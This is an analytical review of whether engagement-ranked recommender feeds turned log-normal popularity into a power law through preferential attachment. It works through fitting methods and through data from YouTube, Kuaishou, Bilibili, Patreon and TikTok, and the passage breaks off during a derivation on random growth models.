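# Does preferential attachment explain power-law popularity in engagement-ranked recommender feeds?

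## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

On social media, a small fraction of posts gets most of the views, and most posts get few or none. Two distributions, the log-normal and the power law, describe this kind of unevenness, and each has a standard explanation. Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement may have shifted popularity from a log-normal distribution to a power law. The suspected cause is preferential attachment, a process in which items gain popularity in proportion to how popular they already are.

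Suppose two posts have equal appeal, meaning that anyone who sees them is equally likely to enjoy either one. The first goes up at a busy hour and gets forty views before the second gets five. A week later, the first has 200,000 views and the second has 300. The feed may have shown the first post more often because it was ahead, or placed it higher on the screen, where more people look. A model may have overestimated its appeal because of its lucky early views. Or perhaps the feed did none of these things, and random ups and downs compounded.

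Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a platform on which all posts are equal. Each of 1,000 artificial users received a feed of up to 12 recent posts and reacted to one at random. When the feed ranked posts by the reactions and comments they had already collected, a post's count at two hours old predicted its later exposure almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Under collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories liked, the correlation never reached 0.03. So luck alone can separate two equal posts, but whether it does depends on the ranking rule. The 0.98 probably overstates how well early counts predict which of the successful posts will get the most exposure, because fewer than 2 posts in 100 ever reached a feed under popularity ranking, and much of the correlation presumably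 comes from the gap between those few and the rest.

Real platforms offer a rougher version of the same comparison. *The Untold Story of the Clones* (2013) examined copies of the same content on YouTube and found that a copy gained new views roughly in proportion to the views it already had. Preferential attachment predicts this pattern, but a search engine that favours popular videos could also produce it.

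In the standard account, which is about a century old, popularity ends up close to log-normal if each period multiplies an item's popularity by a random factor that does not depend on its current popularity. If instead each new view goes to an item with probability proportional to the views it already has, while new items keep arriving, popularity ends up with a power-law tail. A feed that promotes whatever has already drawn engagement closely resembles the second process, so the argument is that engagement ranking should have replaced log-normal popularity with power-law popularity. However, *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2001) shows that small changes to the growth process can switch the outcome from one shape to the other, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the process.

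The argument joins three claims, and any of them could fail while the others held:

- Has the shape of popularity changed since platforms began to rank by engagement?
- Would preferential attachment produce that change?
- Does a ranker that learns from engagement behave like preferential attachment?

### Exposure, engagement and popularity

A feed is the scrolling list of posts a platform shows a user. In an engagement-ranked feed, a trained model called the ranker scores candidate posts by how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or keep watching them, and the highest-scoring posts appear at the top. Users' reactions then become training data for the ranker. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) defines this cycle as the feedback loop.

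Exposure is the number of times an item is shown to users, whether or not anyone responds. Engagement is the user activity that the platform records, such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. Popularity is the total views or engagements an item or creator has received, and this total means little unless the period is stated.

A view can be closer to exposure or to engagement, depending on the site. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the next video plays as soon as the user scrolls, so a view is not much more than an exposure. On a site where people click a video to open it, a view records a choice. In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 248 million Kuaishou videos with 4.7 million on Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos, and counted the views each video received in its first seven days. The fixed window keeps older videos from looking more popular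 just because they have had longer to collect views, but a view still means different things on the two sites.

Item-level popularity is the popularity of a single post or video, and creator-level popularity is that of the account that made it. A platform can concentrate views on fewer videos without concentrating them on fewer creators. Chen and colleagues found that views were more unequal across videos on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, but that ordinary creators had a better chance of producing a hit on Kuaishou. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, popularity ranking gave some exposure to only 1.8% of posts but to 29.2% of creators.

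### The two distributions

Write x for an item's popularity. Popularity is log-normal if ln x follows a normal bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The density, meaning the relative frequency of items around each value of x, is then

f(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The median item has a popularity of e^μ, and σ sets the spread. At σ = 3, an item one standard deviation above the median has about 20 times the median's views.

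A power law has the density

f(x) = ((γ − 1) / m) · (x / m)^(−γ), for x ≥ m and γ > 1,

where m is the popularity above which the law holds. Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, as Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, points out, so most claims concern only the tail. A lower γ means a heavier tail and more concentration. At γ of 3 or less the variance is infinite, and at 2 or less so is the mean. In practice the average of a sample then depends on its few largest members. A log-normal has a finite mean and variance whatever its σ.

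The share of items with popularity of at least x is (x / m)^(−(γ − 1)). Its exponent is one less than the density's, which often causes confusion. If γ = 2.5, a tenfold increase in x makes the density about 316 times lower but the share only about 32 times smaller.

Published exponents need checking for this, because authors use α for different quantities. Newman uses it for the density exponent, called γ here, while Mitzenmacher uses it for γ − 1. *A Study on the Characteristics of Douyin Short Videos* (2019), which covers TikTok's Chinese sister app, uses it for the rate at which popularity falls with rank, counting from the most popular video. That exponent equals 1/(γ − 1), so the study's value of 0.552 corresponds to a γ of about 2.8.

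A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor. On such a plot, the density of a power law is a straight line with slope −γ, and the cumulative share is a straight line with slope −(γ − 1). A log-normal is a curve that bends steadily downward.

The Gini coefficient condenses inequality into one number, from 0 when all items are equal to 1 when a single item has everything. With n items in order from least to most popular,

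G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

Chen and colleagues report a Gini of 0.977 for views across Kuaishou videos and 0.959 for Bilibili. They left out videos that nobody watched, which lowers the Gini. If only a share c of items has any popularity, the Gini over all items is 1 − c(1 − G′), where G′ is the Gini among the items that have some. Morini and colleagues included posts that nobody saw and found a Gini of 0.99 for exposure under popularity ranking. With c at 1.8%, the Gini would have been 0.982 even if all the posts that were shown had been shown equally often. Almost all of that inequality is between posts that were shown and posts that were not, so it is not evidence about the shape of the tail.

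Nor does the Gini identify the shape when both studies treat zeros alike. The same goes for the "80/20 rule", as these values, calculated from the two densities, make plain:

| Distribution | Gini | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 1.68 | 0.77 | 80% | 26% | 8% |
| Power law, γ = 2.16 | 0.76 | 80% | 53% | 39% |
| Log-normal, σ = 3 | 0.97 | 98% | 75% | 46% |

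The narrower log-normal and the power law both follow the 80/20 rule and have nearly the same Gini coefficient, but the most popular 1% of items hold 26% of the total under the log-normal and 53% under the power law. The wider log-normal is more concentrated than the power law on every measure in the table. Evidence that the distribution's shape has changed is therefore not evidence that concentration has risen, or vice versa.

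### Why the shapes look alike

The slope of a log-normal on a log-log plot follows from its density. Taking logarithms gives

ln f(x) = −ln x − ln(σ√(2π)) − (ln x − μ)² / (2σ²),

and differentiating with respect to ln x gives the local slope:

−1 − (ln x − μ) / σ².

Each tenfold rise in popularity steepens the slope by ln 10 / σ², or about 2.303 / σ². This produces an obvious bend at σ = 1, where the change is 2.3, but the change is only about 0.26 at σ = 3.

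Suppose views are log-normally distributed with a median of 100 and σ of 3. The log-log slope is −1 at 100 views, −1.51 at 10,000 and −2.02 at a million. Between 100,000 and 10 million views, it goes from −1.77 to −2.28, so someone who plotted only those videos, with some noise in the data, could easily report a power law with γ near 2. Close to the median, the log-normal resembles a power law with a different exponent. Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman (2007) note in *The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* that a log-normal with large variance behaves like a power law with exponent −1 over a range of values.

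Small samples make power laws harder to identify. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a log-normal, a power law and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They then tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. They found the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies, and could rule out the log-normal in just one case. They concluded that it is "extremely difficult to tell the difference between log-normal and power ...".

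One of their cases concerns online popularity directly. Newman had earlier fitted a power law with γ = 2.40 to visits by America Online customers to web sites on a single day, though he called some such identifications unconfirmed. Clauset and colleagues tested similar data on about 120,000 sites and rejected the power law. A log-normal fitted much better than the pure power law, and a power law with a cut-off at the top also fitted clearly better.

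Studies of short video, like older work, judge the distribution by eye. *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery, plots the play counts of 2.65 million TikTok videos, finds that 20% of them have 80% of the views, and calls the distribution Pareto, another name for a power law. However, a log-normal in the table above has the same 80/20 split. *SILC* also reports that the counts are more skewed than Zipf's law, which is itself a power law and forms a straight line on log-log axes. A log-normal would also depart from that line.

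The Douyin study is more careful on this point, reporting that its full popularity curve is not straight and that only the 5,000 most popular videos fit Zipf's law. By that fit, the top video is about 110 times as popular as the 5,000th. The slope of a log-normal with σ = 3 changes by only about 0.5 over that range, so the straight stretch is weak evidence for a power-law tail.

### What depends on the answer

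If preferential attachment governs a feed, chance decides which of several equally good posts wins, and rerunning the same week would produce a different winner. If the ranker mainly selects for fitness, an item's own power to attract engagement when shown, roughly the same posts would win again. The difference matters to creators who make their living from views. They can't tell which explanation is right from the shape of the distribution, because fitness may be as unevenly distributed as luck.

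Buying early engagement helps most where a higher count itself brings more exposure. Where the ranker uses early responses only to estimate appeal, bought likes help until genuine responses correct the estimate. In an experiment reported in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people saw screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same post at different positions. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut its odds of engagement by about 40%, while the displayed vote and comment counts had no significant effect. This suggests that bought votes would work more by lifting a post up the page than by impressing readers. However, all the posts came from near the top of a popular feed, and a count may matter more for an unknown post.

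The remedy for concentration also depends on the cause. If high engagement counts win items more exposure, which raises their counts further, a platform can give counts less weight or reserve some exposure for items the ranker has little data on. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of exploration on the grounds that it improves learning as well as fairness. If concentration comes from items' positions in the feed, varying the order from user to user would help more. If the most popular items really are more appealing, spreading exposure means showing users more items that appeal to them less.

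*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models replacing the ranker with a chronological feed for every user. In the model, users spread their retweets more evenly over the accounts they already retweet, but engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user. Engagement rose in about a third of the runs, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

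## What popularity data from feeds show about a shift

If engagement ranking moved popularity from a log-normal distribution to a power law, the change should show up in the tail, where the two distributions differ most. Detecting it requires popularity counts from before and after the feed adopted engagement ranking, and a statistical method that distinguishes the two distributions better than looking for a straight line on a log-log plot. Such a method exists, but the counts are much harder to get.

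### How to test a tail

The standard procedure comes from Clauset and colleagues. It begins with maximum likelihood, which picks the value of γ that makes the observed data most probable. If n items have a popularity of at least m, the estimate is

γ̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m),

with a standard error of about (γ̂ − 1) / √n. Views are whole numbers, so m − ½ should replace m in the formula, and the result is then accurate to about 1% as long as m is at least 6.

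Many researchers have instead fitted a line to a log-log histogram and taken its slope as the exponent. Clauset and colleagues tried both methods on 10,000 values they generated from a power law with γ = 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50, while lines fitted to the histogram gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on bin width, with error bars of only a few hundredths.

The cutoff m also has to come from the data. If m is too low, the fit includes items that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit excludes items that do. Clauset and colleagues fit the exponent above each candidate cutoff and keep the cutoff that gives the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more items above the cutoff.

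Any data set has a best-fitting power law, even if it fits badly, so researchers then test whether the fit is plausible. They generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and count how many lie further from it than the real data do. If 10% or fewer do, they reject the power law.

A power law can pass this test and still fit worse than a log-normal. The last step therefore compares the two over the same items with a likelihood ratio:

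R = Σ [ln f_power(xᵢ) − ln f_log-normal(xᵢ)].

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the log-normal. If R is not significantly different from zero, the data don't distinguish between them. This comparison matters most for platform data, because with millions of items the plausibility test will reject a power law over negligible deviations.

Studies that skip the comparison can report a change in γ when the distribution has not changed. For a large sample from a log-normal with σ = 3, the formula above gives γ = 1.63 when a power law is fitted to the top 16% of items, 1.89 for the top 2.3%, and 2.18 for the top 0.13%. With 1,000 items above the cutoff, the standard error is below 0.04 in every case. Two researchers using different cutoffs could therefore report significantly different exponents for the same distribution, as could one researcher whose cutoff changed between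 two years.

### The starting point on YouTube and Twitter

The idea of a shift assumes that popularity was log-normal to begin with. Researchers crawled YouTube in 2007, when people found videos through search, related-video links and most-viewed lists. The popularity distributions they measured don't support that assumption very well.

Cheng, Dale and Liu (2007), in *Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing*, ranked more than 100,000 YouTube videos by views. The log-log plot of views against rank was straight for about the first 2,000 videos and then fell far below that line. The Weibull and gamma distributions, which have thinner tails, fitted better than Zipf's law. But the departure from the line was among the less popular videos, so it is weak evidence about the top of the distribution. The crawl also started from YouTube's lists of popular videos and followed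 links from there, so it probably missed many videos with very few views.

Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the Video Popularity Characteristics of Large-Scale User Generated Content Systems*, avoided this problem by collecting every video in two YouTube categories, along with videos from Daum, a Korean site. On both sites, the top 10% of videos had nearly 80% of the views. In the middle of the range, popularity followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude, with γ between 1.5 and 2.5 depending on the category. In some categories, the most popular videos had fewer views than a power law predicts. A power law with an exponential cutoff, which falls off much faster above some size, fitted these categories best. It also fitted best when they plotted views against rank to examine the unpopular videos, followed by the log-normal.

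They attribute the shortfall at the top to people seldom watching the same video many times, so a very popular video runs out of new viewers. They simulated users who picked videos according to Zipf's law. The tail stayed straight when users could pick the same video repeatedly but bent when they couldn't, and it bent more as each user watched more videos or as the number of available videos fell. Similarly, in the real data, views in YouTube's science category over a single day followed a clear power law, while views over a longer period had a bent tail.

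The tail can change shape with the length of the observation period even when the site stays the same, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a shift. The log-normal is also a doubtful starting point, because popularity on early YouTube was closer to a power law truncated at the top, according to Cha and colleagues. Early YouTube also had feedback from popularity, since it published lists of its most viewed videos.

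Attention was also extremely unequal between creators before Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in February 2016. *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, which appeared a month earlier, found that the top 1% of Twitter users got far more attention than the other 99% combined. Activity was much more evenly spread, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59 for the number of tweets users posted and 0.68 for the number of accounts they followed. So most of the inequality in attention did not come from some users posting more than others.

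### Kuaishou and Bilibili

The largest data set from a modern recommender feed is the one Chen and colleagues collected from Kuaishou. They compared Kuaishou videos from 29 July to 12 August 2024 with Bilibili videos from the same period. They report that 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou come from algorithmic recommendations.

Kuaishou had a larger share of its videos at both extremes of popularity than Bilibili. Of Kuaishou's 248 million videos, 36.1% got no more than 10 views in their first seven days, compared with 15.9% of Bilibili's 4.7 million. About 7,000 videos passed 5 million views on Kuaishou, compared with 38 on Bilibili. The top 0.1% of videos received 58.8% of all views on Kuaishou and 28.9% on Bilibili. The Gini coefficients are close to their maximum on both sites, so they show little of this difference.

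Chen and colleagues showed that the two distributions differ, but they did not fit a curve to either tail. Their published shares still allow a rough check. If popularity followed a pure power law, the top fraction p of videos would have a share of the views equal to

p^((γ − 2) / (γ − 1)).

If popularity were log-normal, the share would be Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the top fraction p of a normal distribution lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. Each published share then implies a value for γ and one for σ. If either distribution were right, its parameter would be the same in every row.

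| Videos | Kuaishou: share of views | Implied γ | Implied σ | Bilibili: share of views | Implied γ | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 98.4% | 2.01 | 3.0 | 97.7% | 2.01 | 2.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 58.8% | 2.08 | 3.3 | 28.9% | 2.22 | 2.5 |
| Top 0.01% | 22.7% | 2.19 | 3.0 | 6.8% | 2.41 | 2.2 |

A pure power law fits both sites poorly, although this calculation uses only summary figures and can't replace a fit to the full data. The small differences in γ matter because shares are very sensitive to γ near 2. A power law that matched the 58.8% on Kuaishou would give the top 0.01% of videos 49% of all views, more than twice their actual share.

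The power law may hold only in the tail, so a fairer test starts at the top 20%. On Kuaishou, the top 0.1%'s share of the top 20%'s views then implies a γ of 2.1, and the top 0.01%'s share of the top 0.1%'s views implies 2.7. On Bilibili, the values are 2.3 and 3.7. The tail steepens on both sites, as a log-normal's would. A power law could still hold within the top 0.1% (about 248,000 videos on Kuaishou), but testing that would require more than the published figures.

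The log-normal does better on Kuaishou, where σ stays between 3.0 and 3.3. In a separate check, the proportions of videos with no more than 10 views and with more than 5 million views imply a σ of 3.0 on Kuaishou and 2.5 on Bilibili. But the fit is far from exact. With σ at 3.0, the top 0.1% of Kuaishou videos would have 46% of the views, whereas they had 59%. On Bilibili, σ falls steadily towards the most popular videos, so they have fewer views than a single log-normal would give them. Perhaps they had few potential viewers left, as on early YouTube.

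Kuaishou, which relies heavily on recommendations, has more concentrated views than Bilibili, but its distribution is closer to a log-normal than to a power law. This fits poorly with the idea that engagement ranking turns a log-normal distribution into a power law. It is compatible with the weaker idea that recommendation widens the distribution, but the comparison doesn't show that recommendation is the cause, because the sites differ in many other ways. Kuaishou had about 53 times as many new videos, its median video was 18 seconds long compared with 59 seconds on Bilibili, and its videos play without a click.

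The results for creators are evidence against preferential attachment at the level of accounts. Chen and colleagues ranked all videos by views and measured how much each creator's videos varied in rank, using creators who had posted at least three. On Bilibili, the most and least popular creators got fairly consistent results, while those in the middle varied more. On Kuaishou, results varied more than on Bilibili at every level of popularity. Creators whose typical video ranked in the bottom half also had a better chance of a hit, defined as a video in the top 5%, on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, and the advantage was greatest for the least popular creators. If views went mainly to accounts that were already popular, creators' results should have been more consistent on Kuaishou, where views are more concentrated. Any rich-get-richer process there must therefore work mostly on individual videos.

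### Creator earnings on Patreon

The most direct claim that recommendation feeds have made the tail heavier comes from *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026), a study of monthly earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators by subscription. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so its creators find their audiences mostly on other platforms. The researchers reasoned that earnings would reflect how those platforms distribute attention. They bought data from Patreon on 104,719 creators for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024, kept those who earned more than $10 a month and listed at most one social media platform, and fitted a power law to the earnings for each platform.

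| Platform | Observations, all years | Estimated γ | Mean earnings ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 23,435 | 1.80 | 5.3 |
| Instagram | 35,879 | 1.84 | 3.8 |
| Twitch | 1,793 | 1.93 | 4.3 |
| Facebook | 8,458 | 1.94 | 3.2 |
| Patreon only | 83,950 | 2.24 | 4.9 |
| Twitter | 47,564 | 2.35 | 5.2 |

The exponents fell over time on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook, which means earnings became more concentrated. They fell most on Instagram, from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, while Instagram was filling more of its feed with recommendations from accounts that users did not follow. Strauss and colleagues describe the exponents near 2 as a sign of preferential attachment, but they treat algorithms as only one plausible cause among several.

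Their own model fits the estimates poorly. In that model, each new unit of attention goes to a random creator with probability p and otherwise to a creator in proportion to existing popularity, which produces a tail with γ = 1 + 1/(1 − p). Since p can't be negative, γ can't be less than 2. Yet the estimates for the four platforms where the rich-get-richer effect is supposedly strongest are all slightly below 2. For YouTube and Instagram, the gap is probably too large to be sampling error. The YouTube estimate has a standard error below 0.01, with about 11,000 observations in the fitted tail.

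The paper also mixes up the two kinds of exponent. It defines α as the exponent of the density, called γ here, but a footnote uses α for the exponent of the share of creators above a given income. Another note says the mean is finite when α is below 2, but a density with such an exponent has an infinite mean. An appendix derives an exponent of 2 from the original preferential attachment model of Barabási and Albert, but this is the exponent of the share. The matching density has γ = 3, so the estimates near 2 are far from that model's prediction.

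This objection might not rule out preferential attachment, because earnings may not be proportional to attention. Strauss and colleagues note that popular creators may be better at turning viewers into paying subscribers. If earnings per unit of attention rise with attention to the power β, total earnings rise with attention to the power 1 + β, and γ − 1 for earnings equals γ − 1 for attention divided by 1 + β. With β = 0.25, attention with γ = 2 would produce earnings with γ = 1.8. But then the earnings exponent no longer measures how a platform distributes attention, and it could change because creators get better at selling subscriptions.

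Earnings also may not follow a power law at all. For YouTube, the fitted power law covers the 47% of observations above about $50 a month. With γ = 1.8, it predicts that about 28 of them should exceed $87,802, the highest amount in the data. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that on most platforms the highest earnings fall below the fitted line. They checked their exponents by comparing several estimation methods, but all the methods estimate a tail exponent, so their agreement doesn't rule out a log-normal distribution. Ruling it out would require comparing the two distributions directly.

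The exponents may differ between platforms because of the cutoffs. The power law is fitted to the top 47% of observations on YouTube but only the top 5% on Twitter. If earnings on both platforms followed the same log-normal with σ = 1.7, fitting a power law to the top 47% would give γ = 1.76 and fitting it to the top 5% would give 2.41, a difference slightly larger than the gap between the two platforms. The ratio of mean to median earnings, in the last column of the table, suggests the same explanation. It is almost equal for YouTube and Twitter, and higher for Twitter than for Instagram or Facebook, although Twitter's exponent is the highest and should indicate the least concentrated tail.

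The evidence for the fall on Instagram has further problems. The data include only 414 Instagram creators in 2018, compared with 14,589 in 2021 and 20,876 in 2024, so the trend's starting point is estimated from perhaps 170 creators in the tail. The later samples are large enough that chance can't explain the drop between 2021 and 2024. But 2024 is also the year in which the estimation methods disagree for Instagram, because the tail falls away faster than the fitted line. Many creators had also joined by then, and the median fell from $69 to $53. Finally, creators can hide their earnings, and those with more paying subscribers do so more often. Strauss and colleagues filled in the missing amounts with a linear model based mainly on subscriber numbers, so estimates make up more of the data in the tail than elsewhere.

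Earnings among creators who listed no other platform also have a heavy tail, with γ = 2.24, even though Patreon has almost no recommendation system of its own. Some of these creators presumably have audiences on sites they did not list, but very unequal earnings may arise without a ranked feed.

### TikTok

TikTok has relied on recommendations from the start, so its data can show what popularity looks like under such a feed but provide no earlier baseline. For *#TulsaFlop*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020) collected 80,682 videos from 616 users who had urged people to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally and then stay away. The top 1% of these videos had 76% of the plays, and the top 10% had 93%.

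These figures are the best hint of a tail heavier than a log-normal's. In the sample, 37% of videos had no more than 100 plays and 86% had no more than 1,000. A log-normal that matches both numbers has a σ of about 1.6, and its top 1% would have only about a quarter of the plays, compared with 76% in the sample. A power law in the upper tail could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of creators with different audiences, because combining log-normals with different medians or spreads can produce a heavier tail than a single log-normal fitted to the middle of the distribution. The sample was also far from random, and it combined videos of different ages.

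As on Kuaishou, a creator's follower count was only a weak predictor of a video's plays, with a rank correlation of 0.48. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers had a video with more than 2 million plays, while none of their other videos passed 100,000. Bandy and Diakopoulos also found a correlation of 0.86 between plays and likes, which they took as a sign of a feedback loop, but more plays would bring more likes even if likes had no effect on the feed.

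The one published power-law fit for TikTok is hard to interpret because the reported exponent and the reported share of plays going to the top videos can't both describe a pure power law. *SILC* reports an exponent of 1.62 for play counts, which corresponds to γ = 2.62 because *SILC* defines its exponent as γ − 1. Under that law, the top 20% of videos would have 54% of the plays, but *SILC* reports 80%, which would need a γ of about 2.16.

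How the videos entered the data set matters even more. They came from the feeds of 100 TikTok users who donated their data, and a popular video is more likely to appear in someone's feed. If that chance is proportional to the video's view count x, the density in the sample is proportional to x times the true density, which lowers the exponent by one. A γ of 2.62 among the videos in the feeds would then mean 3.62 among all videos. If the true distribution is log-normal, the same sampling raises the median but leaves σ unchanged. Comparing exponents from a sample of feeds with exponents from a sample of uploads could therefore show a large shift that comes entirely from the sampling.

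*What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2024) provides the closest thing to a series over time. The researchers sampled 577,517 videos posted between 2018 and 2023 and plotted the distribution of views for each year from 2019, but did not fit any distribution to the data. Every year's distribution had a heavy tail, and the curves moved to the right as the platform grew. Growth alone could produce this movement, because multiplying every video's views by the same number moves the curve sideways on logarithmic axes without changing its slope.

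The sample also had faults that would make a change in the popularity distribution's shape hard to trust. More than half the videos were posted on a Saturday and some days of the month were missing, probably because the service was malfunctioning. The mix of countries also changed greatly. India supplied over 40% of the videos from early 2019, before its government banned TikTok in 2020.

Other ways of collecting TikTok data give very different results. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) ran the same searches in August 2025 through the official service and through Apify, a commercial tool that copies what TikTok's website displays. For hashtags and keywords, the two sets of videos did not overlap. Apify's videos had far more views, likes, shares and comments, and covered much longer periods. For #fyp, they spanned between five and a half and seven years, compared with between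 eight minutes and two months for the official service. Very new videos have had little time to collect views, which may explain part of the gap in views.

Jeon and colleagues could not say which tool was more accurate, because nobody outside TikTok has the full set of videos to compare them with. TikTok opened the official service only in 2023, so earlier researchers had to use scrapers or collect videos by hand. Anyone comparing older studies with newer ones could easily mistake a change of tool for a change in popularity.

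### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured the shape of the tail on one platform before and after it introduced engagement ranking, or to have compared the tails produced by chronological and ranked feeds among real users. The shift from log-normal to power law is a conjecture, and the evidence for it comes from comparisons between different platforms, periods and measures of popularity.

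Some studies come close to the comparison needed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) measured how unevenly X distributed exposure among accounts in the timelines of the study's monitoring accounts, but it used the Gini coefficient, which can't identify the shape of the distribution. Morini and colleagues made the right kind of comparison, but in a simulation rather than with real users. They included a mostly chronological feed, in which up to 60% of places went to the newest posts from accounts the user followed, and estimated the full distribution of how often each post was recommended.

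Another simulation, *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026), compared several ranked feeds with a randomly ordered one. When every user had the same number of connections, exposure was most unequal in the feed that auctioned places and the feed that ranked posts by quality. Ranking by quality doesn't use past popularity, so a ranked feed can concentrate exposure without preferential attachment. This study, too, reports inequality but not the shape of the tail.

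A platform could run the missing test on its own records. It would need view counts for every item posted before and after the change, including items that nobody saw, with each item's views counted over the same number of days after posting. A log-normal with σ = 3 gives a fitted γ of 1.98 for the top 1% of items and 2.39 for the top 0.01%, while a power law gives the same γ for both. With ten million items, the standard error on the second figure would be about 0.04, so the difference would be easy to detect. The most popular items would be the hardest to interpret, because a shortage of new viewers can make a true power law look like a log-normal in that range. Randomly assigning the two kinds of feed to equal-sized groups of users would help, because the shortage would then affect both groups similarly.

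## How multiplicative growth produces log-normal popularity, and sometimes a power law

If a platform ran this test and found that a log-normal had turned into a power law, preferential attachment would be only one possible explanation. Multiplicative growth, the standard source of the log-normal, also produces power laws when items differ in age or cannot fall below a minimum size, even if they don't compete for attention.

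### Gibrat's rule

Around 1930 the economist Gibrat described a kind of growth in which size changes by a random percentage each period, and the percentage does not depend on the current size. The idea was not new even then. Mitzenmacher traces an equivalent process to 1903 and the log-normal distribution itself to about 1879. If X is an item's popularity and F is the random factor, then

X_t = F_t · X_(t−1),

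and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln X_t = ln X_0 + ln F_1 + ln F_2 + … + ln F_t.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms with finite variance is close to normal. So ln X is close to normal and X is close to log-normal, whatever the distribution of the individual factors. If ln F has standard deviation v in each period, then σ = v√t after t periods.

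Chance alone can produce large differences in popularity among a large number of identical posts. If each post's popularity is either multiplied or divided by 1.5, with equal probability, at each of 30 steps, the standard deviation of its final log popularity, σ, is ln 1.5 × √30, or about 2.2. The median post ends where it started, but about 1 post in 124 has at least 22 rises and ends with at least 292 times its starting popularity. Together, these posts hold 40% of the total popularity.

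Sharing can produce this kind of growth if each wave of viewers passes an item on to the next. Leskovec and colleagues used such a model to explain chains of product recommendations at an online retailer. In the model, the number of recommendations in each wave is the number in the previous wave multiplied by the random share of recipients who pass them on. A share can't exceed one, so the waves can't grow, but the same logic applies if each person can forward an item to several others. The measured sizes of DVD recommendation chains had an exponent close to 1, as a very wide log-normal would, although the researchers estimated it by fitting a line to a log-log plot.

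Popularity tends to a log-normal only if every item has had the same number of steps, no item reaches a floor, and the factors have the same distribution for popular and unpopular items. The shape depends less on whether successive factors are independent. If each step in the example has a 75% chance of repeating the direction of the one before, popularity still tends to a log-normal, but σ rises from 2.2 to about 3.8. A feed that gave more exposure to posts that had grown quickly in the previous hour could therefore make popularity much more concentrated without producing a power law.

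The distribution also never stabilizes, because the variance of log size increases without limit under pure Gibrat growth (Gabaix, 2009, *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*). In the example, σ reaches 3 after about 55 steps, so a group of posts can become much more unequal just by getting older.

### Items of different ages

The simplest way to get a power law from growth needs no randomness in the growth itself. Suppose every item's popularity grows steadily at rate g, so that an item of age a has e^(ga) times its starting popularity. Suppose also that ages follow an exponential distribution with rate r, meaning that the share of items older than a is e^(−ra). An item exceeds x times its starting popularity only if it is older than ln x / g. The share of such items is

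e^(−r ln x / g) = x^(−r/g),

which is a power law with γ = 1 + r/g.

Exponentially distributed ages arise naturally if the number of new items grows at a constant rate r, because young items then always outnumber old ones. They also arise on a platform of constant size if every item has the same chance of disappearing each week and a new item replaces each one that does.

If uploads and the popularity of each item both grow by 5% a week, γ is 2. If the growth of uploads slows to 2.5% a week and stays there, γ eventually falls to 1.5, because a larger share of items has had time to become very popular. An observer might attribute the extra concentration to the feed, even though it has not changed.

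Huberman and Adamic, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of the World Wide Web*, applied this reasoning to the number of pages on web sites. They argued that a site adds pages in proportion to those it already has, at a rate that fluctuates randomly, so sites of the same age and average growth rate should have log-normal sizes. But the number of sites had been doubling about every six months, which makes their ages exponentially distributed and produces a power law in size across all sites. Their formula for its exponent accounts for the random fluctuations in growth and reduces to 1 + r/g as they become small.

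γ was about 1.65 to 1.85 in Alexa's crawl of 259,794 sites and 1.78 to 1.91 in Infoseek's crawl of 525,882. With steady growth, a γ of 1.75 would require the average site to double its pages every four and a half months. Huberman and Adamic checked on Xerox's own site that daily fluctuations in growth were uncorrelated, but one site is weak evidence of the typical growth rate. They also estimated the exponents by linear regression on logarithms, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

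They added that sites grow at different average rates. Each rate gives its own power law, and the one with the lowest γ dominates far enough into the tail. Suppose r is 5% a week, 90% of items grow by 2.5% a week and the other 10% grow by 5%. The slow items have γ = 3 and the fast ones have γ = 2. Above nine times the starting popularity, fast items outnumber slow ones, and the tail as a whole approaches γ = 2.

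### Random growth and random stopping

On real platforms, items grow at random rates and for different lengths of time. If they grow by Gibrat's rule for exponentially distributed times, popularity follows what the statistician William Reed named the double Pareto distribution, with one power law above the starting popularity and another below it. Mitzenmacher writes that Huberman and Adamic missed the lower power law and that Reed gave the correct form.

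Let g now be the average change in ln X per period, and v its standard deviation. The upper tail then has

γ = 1 + (√(g² + 2rv²) − g) / v².

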